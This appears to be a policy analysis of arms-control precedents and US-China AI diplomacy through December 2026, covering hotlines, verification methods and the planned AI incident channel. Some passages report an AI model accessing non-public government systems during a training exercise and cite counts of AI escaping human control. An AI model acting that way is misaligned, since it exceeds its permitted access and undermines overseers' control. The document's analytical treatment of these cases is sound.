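Support from professional users has to be interpreted more carefully than the other signs, because professionals can also want an agreement to fail. Zilinskas describes how Soviet biologists, who had fallen behind the West, "play[ed] the military card" to get genetic engineering into their country's laboratories. A weapons programme gave them money and modern equipment, which they would have lost if the Soviet Union had complied with the BWC. Naval officers had reason to want their agreement to work, because a collision could kill them.

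### Why an unverified hotline lasted

The hotline grew out of fears that an accident or miscalculation could start a nuclear war, according to the background to the two governments' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963). The Americans sent their first message on 30 August 1963, using every letter on the machine in a sentence about a quick brown fox. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* reports that operators then tested the line every day, while *In Case of Emergency the Washington Moscow Hotline Turns 50* reports hourly tests.

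The two sides exchanged a few cables after President Kennedy's assassination that November. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leader Alexei Kosygin about American fleet movements so that the Soviets would not misread them. Both countries had changed leaders since 1963, which raises the hotline's score from 2 to 4.

The hotline agreement lasted even though no inspector could confirm that a message on the line was true, probably because governments had so little to gain by breaking it. A government that cut the line would lose its own means of calming a crisis. If it lied, the other side could use satellites and ships to catch the lie, and would be less likely to believe it in the next crisis. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the temptation to cheat was small, so the agreement could last with only a small chance of detecting violations.

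The hotline's survival is weak evidence that it is used. The historian Bernd Greiner told DW's *Ukraine war* that nobody outside the two governments knows whether Washington and Moscow had used it since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, because governments don't disclose such calls.

### Which of this applies to AI

An AI incident channel is more like the hotline and the naval agreement than a missile treaty, because it offers little reward for cheating. The two governments could send test messages and announce that they had done so. This would take almost no effort and would at least show that somebody was at the other end.

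But it lacks the visible incidents and constant contact that helped the navies. A captain could see a dangerous manoeuvre from the bridge and photograph it for the next review, whereas an accident inside an AI laboratory may leave nothing for the other government to see. American and Soviet crews also met so often that both navies always had fresh complaints. Nobody yet knows who would fill the crews' role for AI, or whether they would have enough to discuss every year. The American and Chinese militaries already have hotlines, but calls on them have gone unanswered.

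Missile treaties are harder to copy for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* cites an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison for three differences between AI and nuclear weapons: private companies lead the development of AI, AI is digital, and it changes much faster than nuclear weapons did.

The difference between digital models and physical weapons matters most for promises to give up an existing model. An INF inspector could watch a missile being destroyed and know that there was one fewer, but a government could delete a model's weights in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. A pledge to keep a dangerous model switched off would be more like detargeting missiles, because its owner could reverse it in minutes without outsiders knowing. The 2024 US-China statement on human control of nuclear weapons has the same weakness.

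Future models are easier to control than existing ones because developers need thousands of specialised chips to train the largest models, and inspectors can count chips. An agreement about new training could therefore borrow more from the INF treaty than one about existing models.

Private ownership of AI has some precedent in arms control. Private contractors built American missiles, but the government was their only customer and decided how many to buy. AI companies have many customers and plans of their own, and inspectors in their data centres might see trade secrets worth billions. The Soviet biological weapons programme, however, was partly hidden inside a nominally civilian organisation, and observers of an AI agreement would have to consider that a state might hide a programme inside a company.

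Speed is probably the most serious problem. The naval agreement took four years from the first proposal to the signing, and the Stockholm talks took 33 months. AI models could go through several generations in that time. Rules would also go out of date after signing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and to monitor those above 10²². The upper limit is about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used. But better algorithms get more out of the same computing. If efficiency doubled every year, after three years a run at the limit would achieve as much as 8 × 10²⁴ operations did at the start, about twice what DeepSeek-R1 used. An AI treaty would need a body that could change such limits in months, and the two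 governments would have to trust it to do so.

### What inspectors could check now

Three detailed proposals cover how governments could verify an AI agreement, and they reach mostly the same conclusions about which methods are ready. One is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), reviews the available methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, reviews them in more detail and draws on 18 interviews with experts.

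Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors first have to confirm that a country is using its declared data centres as it says it is. They then have to make sure that it has no undeclared data centres and isn't using known ones for undeclared work. Inspectors under the INF treaty likewise checked declared missiles and looked for others.

The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three use equipment: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three use people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Scher and Thiergart add the simplest method, sending inspectors to count the chips and installing cameras to ensure that none are removed.

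| Method | What it requires | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in data centres and filming them | Physical access for foreign inspectors | Could start immediately, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Protection for people who speak | Needs fairly little preparation, but nobody knows how well it would work |
| National intelligence | No cooperation from the other side | In use already, though third parties can't easily confirm the findings |
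| Intercepting data between chips | Devices that both sides have vetted | A determined state could probably get round it without much more research |
| Power and other sensors | Secure computers on which to re-run some of the declared work | The same |
| Security features in chips | Trusted designs and suppliers, and perhaps new chips | Some features are common, but the same weakness applies |

The methods that are ready are thus the ones already used in the Cold War. This is somewhat reassuring, because they don't depend on an invention, but counting chips shows only where they are. To tell whether somebody is using them for a forbidden training run, inspectors would need the less mature methods or very close access. Scher and Thiergart find it promising, as one option, to restrict the flow of data in and out of small groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could still answer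 users' questions but could not efficiently join other groups to train a large model. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus inspectors on site.

Layers of verification help each other only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each have a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation. If they are independent, all three miss it one time in eight, so the chance of detection is 87.5 per cent. That would be enough for both earlier examples based on Coe and Vaynman's model, which needed detection rates of 28 and 81 per cent. But a government that could frighten its staff into silence would defeat both whistleblowers and interviews. Detection would then fall to 50 per cent, which is enough only for the first example. Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, but the Soviet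 case is discouraging, because the director who defected did so in 1989, more than 17 years after the BWC was signed.

Testing what a model can do is harder than finding the chips that trained it. One country could test another's model inside secure hardware that hides the weights. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this soon, though today's chips may not withstand an attack by a state. The tests are also immature. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* notes that the INF neutron detector measured something physical against a standard that experts on both sides accepted, while no comparable measurement can yet show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Baker and colleagues add that even perfect verification of a technical rule, such as a limit on computing, would not prove that the rule reduced the danger.

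The proposals differ mainly in how optimistic they are. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, largely because it gives inspectors continuous physical access to chips and forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 advanced Nvidia chips outside monitored sites. They concede that governments lack the political will to adopt it. Baker and colleagues, who do not assume such extreme measures, think states could eventually be confident but that much of the technology is still unbuilt or untested. These positions are compatible, since intrusive access can replace missing technology. But access has usually been the concession governments were least willing to make. The Soviet Union took more than three decades to accept the inspections the United States had been proposing.

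Research on verification could be a sign that a government is serious about an agreement. A government that pays for pilot projects, or lets foreign experts attack its monitoring devices, is spending money on tools that would mainly hinder cheating. The evidence would be modest, because the government could have other motives, such as protecting its own chips from theft. But it would be visible before any agreement. Scher and Thiergart warn that several of the methods will take years to develop, so governments that expect to need them would have to start well before they sign.

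## Earlier US-China promises on crisis hotlines and cyber theft

The closest precedents for US-China promises on AI are the two governments' earlier promises to each other. Since 1998 they have agreed to regular talks between their navies and air forces, a telephone link between their defence ministries, and rules for ships and aircraft that meet at sea. In 2015 they also promised not to hack companies for commercial secrets. Officials have usually held the promised meetings and written the promised documents in calm periods, but the Chinese side has often stopped talking in a crisis.

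### A consultation agreement and a collision

The January 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement between the U.S. Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense commits the two militaries to little more than meeting. Its text, the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, provides for an annual meeting of two or three days, with an admiral or general leading each delegation. Experts can form working groups, and the two sides can hold a special meeting if both want one. They choose the agenda by consensus and keep the details private. A side that can't take part only has to give written notice, and either can end the agreement with three months' notice. The agreement doesn't name anyone to call after an accident and, unlike the American-Soviet naval agreement of 1972, has no rules of conduct for crews.

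The two sides also disagreed about the law they were supposed to discuss. The United States holds that its forces may operate and gather intelligence in another country's exclusive economic zone, which reaches 200 nautical miles from the coast. China claims a right to restrict this. According to UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences*, Washington saw the 1998 agreement as one way to work on the dispute. The agreement refers to forces "operating in accordance with international law", a phrase both governments could sign because each read the law in its own way.

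On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. In the first hours American officials struggled to get senior Chinese officials to take their calls. The two militaries did not hold the special meeting the agreement provided for until that September. Their regular meetings were also behind schedule, partly because China had suspended military contacts in 1999 after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade. The U.S. State Department (2002) described the April 2002 session as the third annual meeting, more than four years after the signing.

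### A telephone link and rules for crews

The defence telephone link was meant to deal with the problem of unanswered calls. The two governments announced it in November 2007, signed the agreement in February 2008 and held the first call that April. It gave the defence ministries a secure line, but officials normally arranged calls in advance, and neither minister had to accept one.

In November 2014 the two defence ministries signed a memorandum setting rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air, which the 1998 agreement had lacked. The memorandum first covered only ships, and the ministries added a section on aircraft in September 2015. The rules are voluntary, but the two sides could review them regularly at the maritime talks. U.S. Pacific Air Forces' *U.S., China Conclude Bilateral Maritime Talks* (2015) records a four-day session in Hawaii a year after the signing. In May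 2016 the Pentagon said two Chinese fighters had flown dangerously close to an American reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea.

### The break in talks and the balloon

The maritime talks took place online in December 2021 and then stopped for more than two years. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China regards as its territory. China responded by cancelling the maritime talks, the annual defence policy talks and calls between regional commanders.

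On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The line was working, but China refused the call. Its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restore all three channels when they met in California in November 2023, and their governments did so within ten months. The defence policy talks resumed in January 2024. The maritime talks followed in April, when the American delegation's leader called them his command's "primary means" of discussing operational safety directly with the Chinese military, according to VOV World's *US, China resume negotiations on operational safety*. The defence chiefs spoke the same month (Robertson,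 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*), and regional commanders spoke in September.

American officials also said in 2024 that dangerous Chinese intercepts of their aircraft had become less common. This decline would matter more than the meetings, but the leaders had promised only to talk, and the evidence for the decline comes only from the American side.

### Two views of what a crisis line is for

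Many Chinese officials and scholars think a crisis line makes risky American behaviour safer for the Americans, and they often compare it to a seat belt that encourages a reckless driver to speed. If the United States knows it can contain an accident, it may send more ships and aircraft close to China. In June 2023 China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, argued that the way to avoid accidents was for foreign forces to stay away from waters near China. On this view, agreeing to manage encounters partly concedes that the Americans have a right to be there.

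Suppose, for illustration, that American aircraft fly 100 missions near China, 2 per cent of them lead to a dangerous incident, and 10 per cent of incidents become a crisis. That makes an average of 0.2 crises. If a hotline halves the chance that an incident becomes a crisis, the average falls to 0.1, and the United States would have to double its flights to bring it back to 0.2. The risk of war alone is therefore a fairly weak reason to refuse a hotline. But China objects to the flights themselves, so 200 flights with a hotline might seem worse to Beijing than 100 without one.

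American officials reply that a hotline that goes unanswered in a crisis fails at the only time it is needed. Austin said in 2023 that dialogue was a necessity, not a reward. The break is also some evidence against the Chinese argument, because the Americans did not stay away during it. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, a period that includes almost the whole break. But Washington has not always followed its own principle, having suspended military contacts with China after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

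A call can go unanswered without anyone refusing it. Chinese officers may need approval from political leaders before they speak to a foreign government, and in the first hours of a crisis those leaders may not have decided what to say. This may explain much of the delay in 2001, whereas in 2023 Beijing chose not to talk and gave its reasons. Governments could shorten the wait for approval by authorising duty officers to pass on basic facts, but better procedures would do little when leaders have decided not to talk.

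### Where the channels stand in late 2026

The maritime talks have continued under Donald Trump. In November 2025, the two sides discussed typical encounters at sea and in the air and reviewed how crews had followed the 2014 rules, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025). Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported that they met again in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where they agreed on topics for 2027.

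Contact between senior commanders has been less regular. Militarnyi's *USA and China Resumed Command-Level Military Contacts After Two-Year Hiatus* (2026) reported in September that these contacts had only just restarted.

A separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. The American account, in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), called the meeting annual and said the two sides had discussed additional channels. A Chinese defence spokesman, quoted in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026), said it was the group's fourth. The group first met in 2020, so it has not met every year. Neither account mentions a decision about who must answer a call, or how quickly.

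In September the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", Xinhua reported. By mid-November divisions inside the US administration were slowing the negotiations, according to Церковный (2026), in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*, a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post. Negotiators had hoped to finish in time for the leaders' summit in Shenzhen. The day after Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, Global Times reported that they had agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, but it did not mention a signed memorandum. This time the delay seems to have come from Washington. At a meeting with the American and Russian leaders in Shenzhen, Xi called for crisis communication mechanisms, which suggests that Beijing's objection to them has softened, at least while relations are good.

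### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The pledge covered trade secrets and other confidential business information, but applied only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The two governments also promised to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, to hold ministerial talks twice a year, starting before the end of 2015, and to set up a hotline for problems with those requests.

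The wording still allowed both governments to spy for national security, and stolen plans for navigation equipment, for example, can help an air force as well as a manufacturer. An outsider who finds a hacker inside a company's network can rarely tell who will use the data. The word "knowingly" created another gap, because a government can deny that it knew what contractors, criminals or patriotic volunteers were doing.

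Washington had put pressure on Beijing for more than a year before the pledge. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers, the first time it had charged a foreign government's personnel with commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on hackers and those who supported them. By about a week before Xi's visit, newspapers were reporting that sanctions on China were close. Obama told business leaders that week that the measures being prepared would "put significant strains" on the relationship if the two sides did not resolve the problem. Xi had already sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for several days of talks. The pressure gave China a clear reason to sign, whether or not it intended to keep the pledge.

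### What happened to the hacking

The best public measurements come from FireEye, an American security company that had investigated many of the break-ins. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) tracked 72 groups that the company believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests, and counted 262 successful intrusions from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them into American networks. The monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

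Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported that, when the figures came out in June 2016, private security executives and government advisers thought China seemed to be keeping its promise. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit and suggested that China may have arranged it to avoid embarrassment. The company concluded that the pledge was one point in a longer change, which it attributed mainly to Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure.

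These causes are hard to separate. The decline started soon after the May 2014 indictments, which fits the argument that pressure worked. But it also started soon after Xi took charge of a new group on internet security that February, and during a campaign against officials who used state resources for private gain. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, credited several causes, including the threat of sanctions, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*.

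The measurements have weaknesses too. FireEye mostly saw its own customers' networks. Its monthly figures count active intrusions, so one long break-in can appear in several months, and part of the fall may only reflect victims removing old intruders. A sceptic quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* thought the sample was too small to show any trend, but MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reported that intelligence officials had quietly supported the finding. If the reorganisation moved the work to more careful hackers, some of the apparent decline came from intrusions going undetected. FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller but "more focused, calculated, and still successful".

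Some intrusions continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Their targets included four firms connected with semiconductors and an American healthcare organisation. In several cases, including the semiconductor firms, FireEye saw the intruders get in but did not see them take data. At an American technology company, a group gathered files about navigation software, apparently to take them. The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline?* (2016) concluded from this evidence that the pledge had made only a small difference.

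A senior American official told Reuters in June 2016 that the government was still assessing whether China was fully complying with its 2015 pledge. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three men from a Chinese security firm with hacking companies until May 2017, though the indictment did not accuse the Chinese government of directing them. In December 2018 prosecutors charged two more men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. American officials now said openly that China had broken the pledge, which China denied.

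The pledge itself probably caused little of the measured fall in hacking. The threat of sanctions that led to it may have caused more. That would help explain the later accusations, because by 2018 the two countries were in a trade war and China had less to lose from another quarrel about hacking. But the later charges do not show that hacking returned to its old level, since prosecutors bring only the cases they can prove and nobody published a series like FireEye's for the following years.

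### Scores, and what was visible at the signing

| Promise | Level at 12 months | Level at 24 months | What happened under strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime consultations, January 1998 | 1 | 1 | No help in the first hours after the 2001 collision |
| Defence telephone link, November 2007 | 2 | 2 | China refused the balloon call in 2023 |
| Rules of behaviour, November 2014 | 2 | 2 | Reviews stopped from December 2021 to April 2024 |
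| Cyber pledge, September 2015 | 2 | 2 | The United States accused China of breaking it in 2018 |
| Restored military talks, November 2023 | 1 | 1 | Maritime talks survived a dispute in November 2024 |

The cyber pledge gets a 2 because officials held the promised talks and agreed on guidelines for requesting help. Someone who compares 2016 with early 2014 could give it a 3, but most of the known change came before the announcement.

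A careful reader could have foreseen from their texts that the military channels would be weak. In the 1998 agreement the two sides promised to meet, and the telephone link allowed ministers to talk but did not require them to. By 2007 China's record was another warning sign, since it had suspended military contacts in 1999 and been slow to respond in 2001.

The outcome of the cyber pledge was harder to forecast. The exemption for security spying, the test of intent and the threat of sanctions were all public in September 2015. From these, an observer could have forecast partial compliance for as long as the threat lasted, which is roughly what seems to have happened. But FireEye did not publish its figures until nine months later, so anyone who saw hacking fall in early 2016 would naturally have credited the pledge.

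The military channels have also worked better than their well-known failures suggest. In November 2024 China refused a meeting of defence ministers because of American arms sales to Taiwan, but the maritime talks went ahead, as Nghiên cứu Biển Đông's *US-China Maritime Military Consultative Agreement (MMCA) 2024* noted. In October 2020 and January 2021 the most senior American general, Mark Milley, reached his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, and assured him that the United States was not about to attack. Milley was offering reassurance, whereas Austin's call in 2023 came just after an American fighter had shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing might be more willing to answer if Washington called to report its own AI accident, which would be more like Milley's calls, and much less willing if Washington called to ask about an accident in China.

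## US-China talks on AI, 2023 to December 2026

AI cooperation became a topic at US-China summits in November 2023. By December 2026, leaders or ministers had announced some form of cooperation after five summits, but the two governments seem never to have issued a joint text on it. Outsiders have had to compare separate accounts, and sometimes only one government has given an account.

### The ban that never appeared

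On 11 November 2023, four days before Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California, the South China Morning Post reported that they were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control of nuclear warheads. No ban followed. In the White House account of the meeting, the two governments committed only to talks about the risks of advanced AI. The Chinese account listed a government dialogue on AI among the results.

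Negotiators may really have discussed what the newspaper's sources described. Half of the supposed ban appeared a year later as a sentence about nuclear weapons, and the other half resembles what Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed in November 2026. But neither government had promised a ban, so anyone who treated the leak as an announcement would have wrongly recorded a broken promise.

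### One meeting in Geneva

The promised talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Two technology officials, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. This difference in roles may partly explain why the Americans talked about misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions.

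In late August Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing. According to the Chinese account, he and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed to arrange a second round of the AI dialogue and a call between regional military commanders. The commanders spoke about two weeks later, but the AI officials seem not to have met again.

During the same visit, the same people promised a commanders' call and another session of the AI dialogue, so a general loss of goodwill can't explain why only the call took place. The call restored a channel that the Americans had wanted back for two years. The AI dialogue had produced no decisions to review and no unfinished work, so probably nobody in either government was pressing for it to meet again.

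### A sentence about nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting.

The statement required little of the United States, which had adopted the same policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and had been urging China to follow. China seems not to have said this at such a high level before. Outsiders don't know whether Chinese planners had ever considered giving AI such a role, so they can't tell whether the statement changed any plans. The statement set up no further meetings and no way to check compliance. The White House presented it as building on the Geneva talks, which is the best evidence that those talks led to anything.

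### The lapse in 2025

The dialogue had already been idle for eight months when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, so the change of government can't be the whole reason it stopped. But the change did make a restart harder. The American officials who had led the talks left, and by April the two countries had raised tariffs on each other to more than 100 per cent. Xi named AI as a promising area for cooperation when he met Trump in Busan, South Korea, that October, but no session followed.

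Both governments seem to have meant this promise when they made it and dropped it later, since they did hold the first meeting. The warning sign in 2024 was that the talks had no fixed schedule and no task, though the warm official summaries of the Geneva meeting made this easy to miss.

### Beijing, May 2026

AI returned to the agenda at Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing. On 14 May, Bessent told CNBC that the delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He also said Beijing wanted to talk because the United States was ahead in AI.

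In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists disagreed about how much the summit had achieved. Junmin Wang, a sociologist, thought its less noticed achievement was to start building institutions, such as a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. Cory Combs, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, called the summit "stronger on vibes than solutions", though he saw real promise in the investment board. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society named the AI protocol as one of two things to watch before Xi's return visit in September.

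Neither government mentioned the protocol in its September statement on AI. It may have become the dialogue and incident channel that they announced instead, but unlike a protocol on best practices, neither requires a government or company to protect its models.

### Two texts in September

The two sides next discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in a single sentence at the end. Four days later in Washington, Xi proposed to Trump that the two sides "continue AI dialogue" and jointly guard against misuse, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

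The White House published the American text late on 25 September, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese text followed on 26 September, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed AI seventh of eight items.

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
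| Its status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Staff, threshold for alerts, procedure | None given | None given |

The two versions match closely enough to show that negotiators had worked on shared wording. Their most obvious difference is what they call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The Chinese text still uses "AI". Either Beijing agreed to the term and then didn't use it, or the White House described an American choice as a joint one.

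The name could matter later because most of today's accidents would not count under the usual meaning of "superintelligence". The administration seems to mean AI in general, but officials would need to settle the term's meaning before they could define an incident.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) noted that the Chinese statement gave little detail. It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". He describes the aim fairly, but the evidence of durability will be whether the working-level contacts continue, since in 2024 they stopped after one meeting.

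### What the channel still lacks

The US and China have so far only agreed to build the channel. In mid-November it still had no announced staff or response procedure, and EconoTimes found no public threshold for alerts. Nothing made public since seems to fill these gaps.

The threshold may be the hardest of the three to settle. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing would surely have wanted a warning. The two texts do not specify whether Washington would have been required to give one, or whether it would be required to give one for an accident in a third country.

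If the threshold for sending a warning were low, the channel would carry too many warnings to handle. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, the British think tank CLTR recorded 306 cases of AI escaping human control in July 2026 alone. Reporting all of them would mean about ten warnings a day. If only one in a hundred qualified, there would be about three a month, which officials could handle. Huxiu reports that the two sides disagree about how to decide which cases qualify. Washington wants warnings about serious threats to national security, but Beijing does not want the Americans alone to define those threats.

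Huxiu also retells a CNN story about American special-operations analysts who relied on an AI chatbot during the conflict with Iran in the spring of 2026. The chatbot misidentified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report on the ship and rejected it. CNN published the story two days before the New York talks, and Huxiu suggests that it prompted the agreement. The timing is weak evidence for this, because Bessent had been discussing AI guardrails since May and neither government has made the connection. Still, such a mistake could start a crisis, and a channel between economic officials might be the wrong place to report it.

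China seems to have wanted to settle such questions in November. In the post *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations. This person said the September talks had been short of time, so the two sides planned to take up specific problems at the next session. Yuyuan Tantian expected them to discuss which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do if a side failed to report.

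| Subject | What Bessent expected in November | What the Chinese post expected |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | A direct line for prompt alerts | Rules on scope, deadlines and failure to report |
| Risk | Best practice in testing models before release | A shared scale for grading risks |
| Human control | Human judgement in command of the technology | A definition of serious loss of control |
| Other countries | Not mentioned | A larger role for them |

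The Chinese list sets stricter requirements for the channel. If it reflects the government's position, it is mildly encouraging, since a government that wanted only the announcement would have little reason to bring up penalties for silence. But the list came from a commentary account, so Beijing could disown it without consequence.

Any procedure also has to make warnings believable. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes quotes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, worries that one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. A government could also mistake an attack for an accident, because the attacker could call it one. If four of 24 warnings about runaway models hid deliberate intrusions, the government receiving them would have to treat each warning as having a one in six chance of being false. Technical logs could help distinguish honest warnings from false ones, but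 they might expose how the model works. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information. This would make the channel easier to agree on but its warnings harder to check.

### The exchange promised for November

The AI Dialogue seems not to have met as a separate session in November. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. A week later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri 2026), a column in the Chinese magazine Caixin, discussed what the two sides should talk about next, and its photo caption still described the dialogue as due that month. By 5 December, neither government appears to have published an account of a session.

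Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, where Huxiu had expected the dialogue to take place. The governments might also count the leaders' conversation there on 19 November as the dialogue. Bessent had said in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue, The Straits Times reported. A delay is more likely than either, because Chinese state media reported September's brief exchange within a day, and both governments would have had good reason to publicise a fuller one.

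A delay of a few weeks would be weak evidence against the agreement, especially with another summit due in December. But the 2024 dialogue also looked merely late for several months, and neither government announced that it had ended.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He called it one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention any such agreement.

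| Point | Bessent, 20 November | Chinese readout, 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of AI | An agreement between the two presidents | Xi's own view that AI should always remain under human control |
| Military decisions | Humans must be involved | Not mentioned |
| AI Dialogue and incident channel | Not in the reported remarks | Not mentioned |
| What the two sides "agreed" | Human involvement in military decisions | To draw up an action plan for the relationship |

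The Chinese readout uses "the two sides agreed" for the action plan but attributes the line on AI to Xi alone, so its drafters evidently chose not to report an agreement on AI. No Chinese official seems to have confirmed Bessent's version since. In November 2024, by contrast, the official Chinese summary included the sentence on nuclear weapons when it was first published.

China's silence doesn't show that Bessent invented the agreement. Xi may have said that humans must control AI, Trump may have agreed, and Bessent may have applied the exchange to weapons. Or Beijing may have accepted the point in private but wanted to consult its military before publishing it. Still, a Chinese spokesman could confirm a real agreement in one sentence, so each week without confirmation makes it a little more likely that Bessent summarized the exchange loosely.

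His wording also varied. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and finally that no major operation should start without a human being. The first version would require a person to take part whenever a defensive system shot down an incoming missile, while the last would let a general order an operation and leave every later choice to machines. The claim therefore has no settled meaning, and it still rests on one government's readout.

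### Chips, export controls and speeches

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quoted analysts who expected these curbs and an unfinished tariff deal to test the improvement in relations.

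New trade restrictions have accompanied these meetings from the start, whether the meetings went well or badly, so they reveal little about any one meeting. The United States tightened its chip controls in October 2023, a month before the California summit. Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese semiconductors on the day of the Geneva talks. On 2 December 2024, about two weeks after the Lima statement, his administration restricted advanced memory chips and more chipmaking tools. China responded the next day by banning exports of several metals to the United States.

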